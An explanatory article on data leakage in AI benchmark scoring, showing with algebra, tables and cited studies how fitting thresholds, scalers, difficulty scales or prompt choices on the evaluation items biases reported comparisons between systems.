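# Data leakage from fitting calibration or normalisation on the evaluation items of AI benchmarks

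## What it means to fit and score on the same items

A benchmark is a set of questions, tasks, prompts or recordings together with a rule for marking what an AI system does with them. Developers, buyers and government institutes use benchmarks to compare systems on capability, such as answering graduate-level science questions, and on safety, such as catching harmful conversations. They often quote a figure other than the share of right answers. Someone may have divided that share by a human result, weighted each question by its apparent difficulty, converted a model's stated confidence into a probability, or chosen the cut-off above which a monitor raises an alarm. Each of these calculations needs numbers from data, and the most convenient data are the benchmark's own questions and answers. Using them may make a comparison too favourable or too harsh, or may not affect it.

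### From item to reported difference

An *item* is a single question, task, prompt or recording that a benchmark scores. Between the items and the published comparison lie five steps:

1. Evaluators choose the items.
2. Each system produces a response to each item.
3. A grader turns every response into a raw score, commonly 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The grader may be an answer key, a program, a person or another language model.
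4. A *fitted step* re-expresses the raw scores. The term covers any part of the scoring whose numbers someone estimates from data, such as a scaler, a threshold, a difficulty scale or a baseline.
5. Evaluators average the results for each system and report the difference.

Many benchmarks are scored without fitting anything. Percentage correct needs no estimated numbers, and neither does pass@k, which gives credit for an item if any of *k* attempts succeeds. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes for outside testers that the choice of rule changes what a benchmark measures, but a rule that evaluators fix in advance is not estimated from the items. Other evaluations do fit a model. NIST, the US standards agency, fitted a generalized linear mixed model (a regression that divides the variation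 in scores among sources such as the items and the systems) to the answers of 22 frontier language models. This one fit produced both accuracy estimates and difficulty estimates for the items of three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

A little notation shows where the problem sits. Let A and B stand for the raw scores of two systems, θ for the numbers inside the fitted step, and g for the calculation that uses them. The reported difference is

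D = g(A, θ) − g(B, θ).

If θ comes from other data, it stays fixed however the two systems answer these items, and D depends only on their answers. If evaluators compute θ from the same items, it changes whenever A or B changes, so a lucky answer affects D twice, through the raw score and through θ.

### An example with two safety monitors

In an invented example, two monitors score the same ten transcripts, five harmful and five harmless, for suspicion on a scale from 0 to 100. A monitor flags every transcript that scores at or above a threshold.

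The old monitor scores the harmful transcripts at 90, 80, 70, 60 and 40, and the harmless ones at 55, 30, 20, 10 and 5. The new monitor scores the harmful ones at 95, 75, 65, 45 and 42, and the harmless ones at 60, 35, 25, 15 and 10. The only remaining step is to pick the threshold.

| Threshold | Old monitor, correct | New monitor, correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50 for both, set on other transcripts | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
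| 50 for the old monitor, 40 for the new one, the 40 chosen on these ten | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 40 for both, chosen on these ten | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The suspicion scores are identical in all three rows, but the old monitor leads in one, the new monitor leads in another, and they tie in the last. The ranking depends on a few transcripts with scores in the 40s. The new monitor may tend to give low scores, and 40 may be the right threshold for it. We can't tell from these ten transcripts, because 40 was chosen for how well it worked on them.

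A result is *in-sample* if it is measured on the data used for the fit, and *held-out* if it is measured on data not used for the fit. *Optimism* is the expected amount by which the in-sample result looks better than the held-out one. In the table's middle row, the new monitor's result includes any optimism, while the old monitor's includes none.

### Leakage and contamination

This problem is usually called leakage, a term from data mining. Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, defined it as the introduction of information about the target (the thing to predict) "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". They drew on industry projects and on public prediction contests that had ended in controversy. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, described leakage by its effect, a spurious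 relationship between the inputs and the target that arises from how people collected, sampled or preprocessed the data.

Both definitions assume a researcher who trains a model on some data and tests it on the rest. In most AI benchmarks, the systems are already trained, and the evaluator fits part of the scoring instead. In this setting, leakage occurs when information from the evaluation items reaches a step that evaluators should have set without them.

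Contamination is a narrower problem, in which a model's training data included benchmark items. It changes the model's responses, whereas a leaky fitted step changes only the number that evaluators compute from them. Even if a model finished training before anyone wrote the benchmark, and so cannot have trained on it, an evaluator can still choose a threshold on the test answers.

Contamination and fitting on the evaluation items also require different defences. In July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation programme that keeps its test data out of developers' reach. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the agency wants to mitigate the score inflation that follows when benchmark data end up in training sets. Keeping test items secret helps against contamination, but on any benchmark, a scorer who holds the secret items can still fit a scale to them.

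### Double dipping, and a count of affected papers

Neuroscientists made a similar argument a few years before the data miners' article. In 2009, *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, criticised the use of one data set both to select what to analyse and to analyse the selection, which it called double dipping. The guide *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis and describes it as recycling data, first to characterise the test variables and then to draw inferences from them.

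The best-known demonstration in the 2009 article tested whether activity in one brain region revealed which task a person was doing and what kind of object the person was looking at. The team used all the scanning runs to select the voxels (small cubes of brain volume) that responded differently between conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones. The classifier identified both the task and the object category with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Random numbers put through the same procedure gave equivalent accuracy. When the team selected voxels using separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the object category, which remained significant.

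The training and test runs were cleanly split, but only after the voxels had been selected, and the same problem recurs in benchmark scoring. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also argued that selection is a special case of weighting, with weights of one and zero, and that noise affects even the fitting of a single mean. Their argument therefore applies to scalers and difficulty weights as well as voxel selection, though the size of the effect can differ greatly.

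They examined 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found that 57 contained at least one such analysis. Another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They did not conclude that the main claims of the 57 papers were wrong, since a paper's claim may not depend on the distorted result and the distortion may be small.

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 article gives the broadest count of leakage in machine learning for the sciences. It collected 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together had found leakage in 294 papers, and sorted the errors into eight types. One type is "pre-processing on training and test set", where a researcher might fill in missing values or rebalance the classes using the whole data set before splitting it. Another is having no test set. When evaluators choose a threshold and judge it on the same ten transcripts, the error is arguably closer to this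 second type, with the threshold in place of the model.

Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, the running list that continues the article, included 648 papers in 30 fields as of May 2024, a figure that Roth (2026) still cited in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*. The list attributes at most 154 of these papers to preprocessing training and test data together. Ten of its 41 reviews name this error, and they account for 154 papers, but most of the ten name other errors as well. The other 494 papers, about three quarters, come from reviews that name only other forms of leakage. One review of legal prediction accounts for 156 of them and names illegitimate input features, temporal leakage and dependence between training and test cases.

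A case outside the list illustrates that last form. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, examined a drone system that recognised rescue gestures with over 99% accuracy. The data came from six people, and a random 90/10 split put samples from the same people on both sides.

The total is probably too low. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code, and the essay *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls a figure of about 650 a likely "vast underestimate". The undercount may be worst for preprocessing, since a scaler fitted before the data are split shows up in code but is seldom mentioned in the paper. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) identified 20 papers published in *Science* over a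 year and a half that used cross-validation (repeated splitting into training and test parts), and seven of them had preprocessed the whole data set first.

None of these surveys is about AI leaderboards, and Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly exclude modelling contests, but one of their case studies is close to a benchmark comparison. Several papers on predicting civil wars had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperform logistic regression, a decades-old method. The researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together in one paper, misused a data set with filled-in values in two others, and used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs in a fourth. Leakage had affected the simple models too, but when Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models no longer did substantively better.

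### Three questions that sort the cases

To judge whether a leak distorts a comparison between two systems, it helps more to ask what went into the fit than where in the pipeline the leak occurs.

As a rough guide, a fit that uses the correct answers is more dangerous than one that uses only the inputs. Roth found close to no effect from scalers on ordinary tabular data, but a substantial one from choosing models by their test results. Statisticians have long treated fits that use only the inputs as safe. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, allows researchers to screen variables on the full data set as long as the screening ignores the labels. However, Moscovich and Rosset showed that steps that use only the inputs can also bias the error estimate substantially, in either direction.

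On a benchmark, it is easy to mistake a step that uses the correct answers for one that uses only the inputs. Anyone who computes the mean or spread of raw scores has used the correct answers, because a raw score already records agreement with the answer key. Some steps do use only inputs, such as scaling the loudness of audio recordings by their range in the test set, but there are fewer of them than one might expect from the word "normalisation".

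It matters whether the fit uses answers from the systems being compared. A human baseline comes from people, so neither model's answers can shift it. A model like NIST's estimates item difficulties from the answers of the 22 systems. If a reader compares two of those systems, their own lucky correct answers have helped set the scale, though this need not favour either of them. Kriegeskorte and colleagues' criterion is that the final result should be statistically independent of the selection when there is no true effect. Selecting on the average response to two conditions and then testing their difference can meet this criterion, but they warn that the independence is not automatic.

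Applying the same straight-line rescaling to two systems on one benchmark can change the gap between their scores, but not which system leads. Fitting the rescaling separately for each system can also change which one leads, because each fit adapts to chance features of that system's results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. It accepts that prompts and settings may need to differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, but wants evaluators to tune them on items separate from those they report. It calls failure to do this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". Monitors that score transcripts differently may also need different thresholds, which is fine if evaluators set those thresholds on transcripts outside the evaluation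 set.

Typical fitted steps, all of them fitted on the evaluation items, answer the questions as follows.

| Fitted step | Uses correct answers? | Uses the compared systems? | Once or separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness scaler for audio items | No | No | Once |
| Human baseline | Yes | No | Once |
| Difficulty scale from a pool that includes the compared models | Yes | Yes | Once |
| Alarm threshold tuned for each monitor | Yes | Yes | Separately |

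The table's entries for a step can change even when the step keeps the same name. For example, if evaluators build a difficulty scale from last year's models and then apply it to two new ones, the scale has the same entries as the human baseline, even though its formula and items are unchanged.

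## Why the same-items fit biases a result, and in which direction

Every benchmark score depends partly on luck. A system that would answer half of all questions of some kind correctly may get 53% or 46% on a sample of 200. When evaluators compute the fitted numbers θ from those same 200 answers, luck also affects the reported difference D through θ. In simple cases, a little algebra shows whether D is too large, too small or about right.

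### Optimism

The simplest fitted step is taking the mean of *n* scores that scatter around a common true value with variance σ² (the average squared distance from that value). Each score pulls the mean slightly towards itself, so the average squared distance of these scores from the mean is only σ²(1 − 1/n). New scores did not affect the mean, so their average squared distance from it is σ²(1 + 1/n). The difference, 2σ²/n, is the optimism of the fit.

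The statistician Bradley Efron showed that the same reasoning covers much more complicated fits. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, write his formula for squared error as

optimism = (2/n) × Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ),

where yᵢ is the observed score on item *i*, ŷᵢ is the value that the fit assigns to that item, and the covariance Cov measures how far the two move together when chance changes yᵢ. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) describes this as the "self-influence" of each response on its own fitted value. If a fit never used yᵢ, the covariance is zero and there is no optimism. If a fit is flexible enough to reproduce every score exactly, its in-sample error is zero, but its error on new answers to the same items is 2σ².

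For an ordinary linear regression with *p* fitted numbers, the sum is 2pσ²/n. The errors below assume 100 items and a correct linear model.

| Fitted numbers | In-sample error | Error on new answers to the same items | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99σ² | 1.01σ² | 0.02σ² |
| 20 | 0.80σ² | 1.20σ² | 0.40σ² |

At this size, fitting one number hardly biases the error, while fitting twenty makes it look a third smaller than it is. The bias is somewhat larger when the comparison is with error on new items rather than on new answers to the old items. For twenty normally distributed inputs, Rosset and Tibshirani's formula for new items gives an optimism of about 0.45σ².

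*Estimating prediction error for complex samples* (2017) states the theorem for a class of error measures that includes both squared error and the deviance, a likelihood-based measure equal to twice the log loss when outcomes are right or wrong. For maximum likelihood fits, the correction in large samples is the penalty used in the Akaike information criterion, two units of deviance per fitted number. A two-number calibration curve fitted to 100 items should therefore show an average log loss roughly 0.02 too low on those items.

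Optimism makes a fit look closer to its data than it is, but this doesn't by itself bias D. A system's reported score improves only if the benchmark rewards closeness. A calibration score does, but rescaling scores by their mean doesn't, which is one reason to expect a leaked scaler to do little harm. Roth puts the bias from leaked scalers at the order of p/n.

The number of fitted parameters can also understate the optimism when the fit involves a search. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) shows that optimism is proportional to a fit's "degrees of freedom", an effective parameter count that can be well above the number of parameters in the final formula. Best subset selection, which tries combinations of variables and keeps the best, generally produces far more optimism than the lasso, which shrinks all the coefficients together, even when both select the same number of variables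 on average. Choosing an alarm threshold by trying a hundred cut-offs and keeping the most accurate is also a search, even though the threshold is a single number.

### Picking the best of several

Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on one system, using a benchmark of 200 items, and reports the best result. The prompts are equally good, and with any of them the system would answer half of all items of this kind correctly.

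The standard error is the typical distance between a measured accuracy and its long-run value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(a(1 − a)/n) for right-or-wrong items, where *a* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of items. For an accuracy of 50% on 200 items, it is √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.5388 standard deviations above the mean (R Documentation, *Expected Value of Order Statistics for Random Sample from Standard Normal Distribution*). Multiplying this by the standard error gives 5.4 points, so the evaluator should expect to report about 55.4%, but to get 50% on 200 new items.

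The gain from selection grows slowly with the number of options, from 2.0 points for two options to 7.2 for thirty and 8.9 for a hundred. (A common shortcut, √(2 ln K) standard errors for K options, is an upper bound and is too high for small K. For ten options, it gives 2.15 standard errors instead of 1.54.) The gain also shrinks slowly with the number of items. Multiplying the items by 100 cuts it only to a tenth, while the optimism of a fixed linear fit falls to a hundredth.

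Real options are seldom equally good, and differences between them reduce the bias because the best option wins more often on merit. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this in decision analysis, where managers pick the project with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in their simulation of three options and shows the bias shrinking more slowly, as the options' true values move apart, than they first reported. When the three options are equal, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors. When their true values lie one standard error apart, the evaluator picks the best option 73% of the time, but the estimate is still too high by 0.54 standard errors (the original article had 0.22). At two standard errors apart, it is too high by 0.21.

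Correlation between the options also reduces the gain. Ten prompts run on the same 200 items share much of their luck, so if the items happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together and the shared rise doesn't affect which prompt wins. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected gain is √(1 − ρ) times the gain for independent options, because only the luck particular to each option contributes. The 5.4-point gain falls to 3.8 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.7 at 0.9. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) likewise finds that the bias is essentially zero as the correlation approaches 1. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows that similarity between models also tightens the bounds on overfitting when a researcher chooses each new model based on earlier test results.

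In Roth's experiments, training a logistic regression from 100 random seeds and keeping the best result gained nothing, because every seed leads to the same model and the scores are perfectly correlated. For random forests, which average many randomly built decision trees, keeping the best seed raised the AUC (the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) by 0.012 with five seeds and by 0.026 with 100. Choosing among algorithms inflated the AUC by 0.013 whether the pool held one, five or eleven of them. Roth attributes this constant figure to the algorithms' correlated errors, but a pool of one offers no choice, so taking the maximum of several scores can't have produced the 0.013 in that case.

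Quoting the top score on a public leaderboard is this kind of selection. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much it overstates the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks with 173 entries in their snapshot. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of the tasks, ranked all the entries again, and recorded how much higher the winner scored on that set than on the full benchmark. After rescaling to 500 tasks, they estimated the overstatement at 0.90 points, which lowers the two tied leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.90 points.

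The best-of-K calculation gives a much larger gain. With 500 tasks and 79% accuracy, the standard error is 1.8 points, so the best of 173 equal and independent entries would gain nearly five points by chance. The actual entries are not equal or independent, because most are too weak to compete for first place and those that do compete tend to solve the same tasks.

Across 14 benchmarks, Xu and colleagues' adjustments for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was for a benchmark with only 50 tasks. To check the method, they ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored the winner on the other half. The winner's score fell by 2.38 points on average, and the correction would have removed all but 0.73 points of that drop. Using half the tasks exaggerates the bias by a factor of about 1.4, and the correction can overshoot when true differences are about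 as large as the noise, so the adjustments are best treated as rough estimates. The bias comes from picking the top entry, so a buyer who had settled on one model before looking at the leaderboard can treat that model's raw score as unbiased.

### Systems measured against a pool that contains them

Selection inflates a result, but some fits on the evaluation items shrink it. A common way to report a score is as a lead over the average of a pool of systems, and that average often includes the system itself. If *x* is its score, and *m* is the mean of the other n − 1 systems, the mean of the whole pool is (x + (n − 1)m)/n. Subtracting this from *x* leaves

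x − pool mean = ((n − 1)/n) × (x − m).

In a pool of ten, a system that scores 10 points above the mean of the other nine is only 9 points above the pool mean, because its own score raises that mean. In a pool of two, the gap is halved.

Dividing by the pool's standard deviation to get a z-score also caps how high that score can go. Suppose nine systems score 50% and the tenth scores 60%. The pool mean is 51%, the standard deviation (with the usual n − 1 in the denominator) is 3.16 points, and the tenth system's z-score is 9/3.16, or 2.85. If the tenth system instead scores 100%, the mean rises to 55% and the standard deviation to 15.8 points. Its z-score is 45/15.8, which is still 2.85, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the system's lead.

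In a pool of n systems, a z-score can't exceed (n − 1)/√n. A system reaches this limit when it scores *d* above n − 1 others that all tie. Its distance from the pool mean is then d(n − 1)/n and the pool's standard deviation is d/√n, so *d* cancels in the z-score. Any differences among the other systems enlarge the standard deviation and lower the z-score. With three systems the limit is 1.15. With two, the z-scores are always +0.71 and −0.71 unless the systems tie, so they don't depend on the size of the gap. In small pools, a reader therefore can't tell from the z-score whether the leader is slightly or far ahead. The limit disappears if evaluators compute the mean and standard deviation from the other systems only.

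### A reference treated as exact

A fitted reference can also leave the reported difference right on average and still make it look more certain than it is. Suppose a model scores 3 points above a human baseline R, and an evaluator prints the model's standard error beside that lead as if R were a known constant. The people who supplied R had good and bad luck too. The variance of the lead is

SE(A)² + SE(R)² − 2ρ × SE(A) × SE(R),

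where ρ is the correlation between the two measurement errors, and the evaluator has kept only the first term.

If the model's score and the human baseline each have a standard error of 3.5 points and their errors are independent, the true standard error of the model's lead is 5.0 points. A reported 95% interval that uses only the model's standard error then contains the true lead about 83% of the time. Shared items can reduce this problem, because questions that are hard for people may also be hard for models, which correlates the two errors. With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the reported interval happens to have the right width, and at higher correlations it is too wide. But if the baseline rests on few answers and its standard error is twice the model's, the true standard error of the lead is still 1.7 times the reported one at a correlation of 0.5.

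An error in R directly affects a claim that a model has passed the human level, but it does not change which of two models leads if both use the same R.

Evidence on how often evaluators understate their uncertainty is limited. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. With standard errors that small, nominal 95% intervals would contain the true value only 57 to 76% of the time. The summary doesn't separate fitted references from other causes. Miller, for example, shows that ignoring the links between questions about the same passage made the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, three times too small.

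### When the bias cancels between two systems

Most readers care about the difference between two systems. A bias that affects both systems cancels out of that difference if the fitted step adds or subtracts the same constant for both, but it may not cancel otherwise. For example, subtracting a pool mean from both systems' scores leaves the gap between them unchanged, even though each system's own lead over the pool has shrunk.

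Like a shared straight-line rescaling, any increasing transformation of both systems' average scores can change the gap between them but not their ranking. A common example is the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy *a* by ln(a/(1 − a)). The step from 50% to 60% is 0.41 on this scale and the step from 80% to 90% is 0.81, so a ten-point gain looks about twice as large near the top. Scales fitted jointly to models and items can also stretch gaps, and in an extreme case double them. An increasing transformation doesn't affect a claim that B beats A, but it may invalidate a claim that B improved on A by more than A improved on its own predecessor.

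This protection covers only transformations of the averages. Suppose A solves six easy items and B solves five hard ones. A leads by 6 to 5, but if a difficulty scale gives hard items double weight, B leads by 10 to 6. The order reverses even though both systems get the same weights, because the weighted total isn't a function of the raw total. Applying the same alarm threshold to two monitors can also reverse their order, because the threshold acts on each transcript before averaging. If the evaluator also chose the weights or the threshold by looking at these answers, the reversal may be due to chance alone.

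Fitting each system separately inflates each system's score by its own amount, and the two amounts cancel on average only if they are equal. Equal effort doesn't guarantee that they are. Roth's random forests gained 0.026 from a search over seeds, while logistic regression gained nothing. An evaluator who gave both methods 100 seeds and reported the best result of each would have favoured the random forests, despite treating the methods identically. Similarly, a language model whose answers vary a lot with the wording of the prompt stands to gain more from prompt tuning than one whose answers vary less.

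*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, let some companies test many private variants of a model and publish only the best one's rating. The paper counts 27 private variants from Meta between January and March 2025, just before the release of Llama 4. To measure the advantage, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Publishing only the higher rating would have gained 8.5 points over the average of the two.

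If the site's published ranges are 95% intervals, the standard error of these ratings was about 11 points, and the highest-rated of 27 equally good variants would have been rated about 20 points too high. This is only an illustration, because some of a company's variants really are better, and releasing a better one is not bias. The simulations in the article are harder to use, because the article reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

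A fit can also favour the baseline. Suppose evaluators try ten equally good prompts on the old system, keep the best, and run the new system with that prompt only. With 200 items and independent chance errors, the old system's score is about 5.4 points too high while the new system's is about right, so a true improvement of 6 points shows up as 0.6. The loss is smaller if the two systems respond to the prompts in similar ways, because the new system then shares some of the old one's luck. Researchers can easily overlook this bias because they tend to worry about flattering their own system and see a well-tuned baseline as a sign of fairness. Keeping only the items that the old system got wrong favours the new system instead, since regression to the mean would raise the old system's score on a second attempt.

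### Running both systems on the same items

Evaluators can still compare two systems on the same items. This paired design is not leakage, because they estimate nothing from the items except the scores. It passes Kriegeskorte and colleagues' test because the expected difference between two equally good systems is zero whichever items the benchmark contains.

Pairing also makes the comparison more precise, for the same reason that correlated options gain less from selection. An easy set of items lifts both scores, and the lift disappears when one subtracts them. In terms of item scores,

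variance of the difference = (Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B))/n.

If two systems have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5 across items, pairing halves the variance of their difference. (Miller reports a reduction of one third for this case, but the formula in the same article gives one half.) For two systems near 50% on 200 items, the standard error of the difference falls from 5.0 points to 3.5 without adding items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing generally and notes that the variance can fall to zero when the two systems' scores are perfectly correlated. Analysts have to compute the difference item by item to get this benefit, unless the correlation is published along with the two averages and their error bars.

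When comparing more than two systems, a paired analysis also needs a correction for the number of comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six openly available models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Six models make 15 pairs, enough for chance alone to make one model look better than the other in at least one pair. Mandujano Reyes finds that claims about which model is better hold up only when the analysis accounts for both the paired results and the multiple comparisons.

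Pairing removes the noise from which items were sampled, but it can't remove a bias that evaluators introduced by fitting on those items. If they tune the new monitor's threshold on the test transcripts and then run a paired test, they get a narrow interval around an estimate that is too high. A larger benchmark also narrows the interval, but some leaky steps introduce a bias that doesn't shrink as items are added.

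The table lists the cases, with sizes taken from the examples above. "Lead" means the new system's reported advantage over the baseline, unless the row names another comparison.

| What evaluators do on the evaluation items | Effect on the reported lead | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Run both systems on the same items and fit nothing | No bias, and less noise | Standard error 3.5 points instead of 5.0 |
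| Subtract the same constant from both averages | None | Gap unchanged |
| Apply one increasing transformation to both averages | Ranking kept, gap stretched or squeezed | Ten points become 0.41 or 0.81 on a logit scale |
| Apply one fitted threshold or set of item weights to both | Either direction, and the ranking can reverse | 6 to 5 becomes 6 to 10 |
| Tune the new system only | Inflated | Up by 5.4 points for the best of ten prompts |
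| Tune the baseline only | Shrunk | A gain of 6 points becomes 0.6 |
| Tune each system separately | Either direction, with cancellation on average only if both gain equally | Best of 100 seeds adds 0.026 AUC to random forests, nothing to logistic regression |
| Compare the new system with a pool mean that includes it | Shrunk | Multiplied by 0.9 in a pool of ten |
| Convert that comparison to a z-score | Shrunk, with a ceiling | At most 2.85 in a pool of ten |
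| Subtract an estimated reference and treat it as exact | Right on average, but often too certain | A 95% interval that holds the truth 83% of the time |
| Quote the top score of a leaderboard | Leader's own score inflated | 0.90 points on SWE-bench Verified |

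## How much leaked preprocessing changes test results

The algebra gives the direction of a bias. To measure its size, researchers run an analysis twice, once correctly and once with a single leak added, and compare the test results. Most of this work concerns preprocessing, which prepares the inputs before a model trains on them, for example by rescaling columns or filling in missing values. Two studies from 2026 measured several leaks side by side. Their results quantify the rough guide that a fit using the labels (the correct answers) is more dangerous than one using only the inputs.

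### Paired runs on tabular data

Roth used 2,047 tables in which each row is a case with one of two labels to predict. The median table has 1,901 rows and 18 input columns. Roth ran five-fold cross-validation on each table, mostly with logistic regression and random forests, then repeated it with the same folds and random seed but with one leak added. The effect of the leak is the change in AUC, given here in points of 0.01.

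Scaling the columns by the mean and spread of the whole table, test rows included, changed the AUC by 0.0 points for both a random forest and logistic regression. The random forest result is weaker evidence, because that model uses only the order of the values in a column, which scaling preserves, whereas logistic regression can respond to scaling. Leaking three steps together (scaling, turning categories into numbers, and compressing the columns into a few combinations) lowered the AUC by 0.7 points (−0.007). Roth attributes this drop to the correct procedure adapting its preprocessing to each fold.

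Choosing a model on the test set had a much larger effect. Roth drew ten configurations at random from a pool of 19 and kept the one with the best test result. Compared with a clean workflow that picked one configuration at random, this raised the AUC on 92% of the tables, by an average of 0.040 across all tables. The average gain was 0.022 with five configurations to choose from and 0.044 with all 19.

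With only one configuration to choose from, the gain should be zero, but Roth measured −2.1 points. Roth attributes this to noise, but over 2,047 tables it is about 25 standard errors from zero, so the leaky and clean workflows must also differ in some other way. If the same offset applies with ten configurations, the gain from choosing is closer to six points than four.

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, used fewer data sets but controlled the leaks more tightly. The study covers six public data sets and two synthetic ones, three kinds of model, five random splits and five leaks, for a total of 600 paired comparisons. Sharma averaged the results within each data set before testing them, since repeated runs on the same data aren't independent evidence.

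| Leaked step | Uses the labels? | Roth, change in points | Sharma, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | No | 0.0 | −0.01 |
| Filling in missing values | No | not reported | −0.11 |
| Scaling, category codes and compression together | No | −0.7 | not tested |
| Selecting columns | Yes | +0.1, or +1.8 with more than one column per ten rows | +1.93 |
| Target encoding | Yes | +2.1 | +2.42 |
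| Stopping training by the test result | Yes | +0.8 | not tested |
| Picking the best of ten configurations | Yes | +4.0 | not tested |

Target encoding replaces a category with the average label of the cases in it. The two studies agree closely on its effect, but Sharma's average covers a wide range, from 0.01 points on a wine data set to 9.79 on a survey about extramarital affairs. Excluding the survey lowers the average to 1.36 across the other seven data sets. Some of the effects are small because the clean AUC was already close to 1, which left little room for inflation.

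Like the search over random seeds, the same leak can favour one kind of model over another. In Sharma's study, leaked column selection added about 2.5 points to logistic regression but only 0.7 to random forests, perhaps because a forest can ignore useless columns.

### The effect of sample size

Roth repeated some of the experiments on random subsets of the larger tables. The table below gives the average inflation in points. The rows up to 2,000 come from 239 tables, and the last two rows come from 152 larger ones.

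| Rows used | Leaked scaler | Best configuration on the test set | Best of ten random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| 5,000 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.5 |

The scaler's effect is small even with 50 rows. Picking a configuration on the test set still gains almost four points with 10,000 rows, mostly because some configurations really are better and there is enough data to identify them, rather than because of leakage. Results from different seeds should differ only by luck, so Roth used the seed column to estimate how much of the gain in the configuration column is luck. By this estimate, luck accounts for 88% of the gain at 2,000 rows and 10% at 10,000.

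These percentages are less certain than they look. Roth reports a gain of 4.5 points for the best of ten seeds in one experiment and 1.6 for random forests in another. With the smaller figure, luck would explain only about 40% of the 4.0-point gain from picking configurations. Luck should also shrink with the square root of the number of rows, but the seed column falls more slowly than that up to 2,000 rows and then much faster, at the point where the set of tables changes. It seems safe to conclude that luck explains most of the gain in small samples and real differences explain most of it in large ones, but the sample size at which this changes is unclear.

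### Why a scaler leaks little and a label-based encoding leaks much

Suppose one column of a medical table names the hospital that treated each patient, and the task is to predict who has a disease. Target encoding replaces each hospital's name with the share of its patients who have the disease. If an analyst computes these shares before splitting the data, the leak works as follows:

1. A hospital with *c* patients gets the encoding (sum of their labels)/*c*.
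2. The sum includes the labels of test patients, so each test patient's own label contributes 1/*c* of a diseased patient's share.
3. Even if the hospital has nothing to do with the disease, patients who have it therefore get an encoding that is higher by 1/*c* on average than patients who don't.
4. The training patients' encodings include their own labels too, so the model learns that a high encoding means disease. It then applies this rule to the test patients, where it works for the same reason.

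If half the population were sick, a useless hospital column encoded this way would by itself reach an AUC of 0.88 with two patients per hospital, 0.75 with five, and 0.58 with fifty. Without the leak, it would score 0.5.

Sharma tested this by adding a column of random categories, unrelated to the label, to each data set. The leaked encoding raised the AUC of logistic regression by 5.87 points when categories had about two rows each, 2.87 with five rows, 1.24 with ten, 0.84 with twenty and 0.61 with fifty. These gains are smaller than the figures for the encoding alone because the model already had useful columns.

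A scaler also uses the test rows, but each of them has little influence, and that influence does not depend on its label. In a table of 1,901 rows, a test value three standard deviations above the mean shifts the mean by 0.0016 standard deviations. The analyst subtracts the same shifted mean from every row, so scaling adds no information about who has the disease. Scaling can still affect a logistic regression that penalises large coefficients, because the scale of a column determines how strongly the penalty acts on its coefficient, but changes this small barely alter the penalty.

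The scaler's leak shrinks as the table grows, but the encoding's leak depends on the number of rows per category, so it need not shrink if new rows keep bringing new categories. Sharma gave every data set about five rows per category, and the largest, the 6,366-row survey, still had the 9.79-point inflation.

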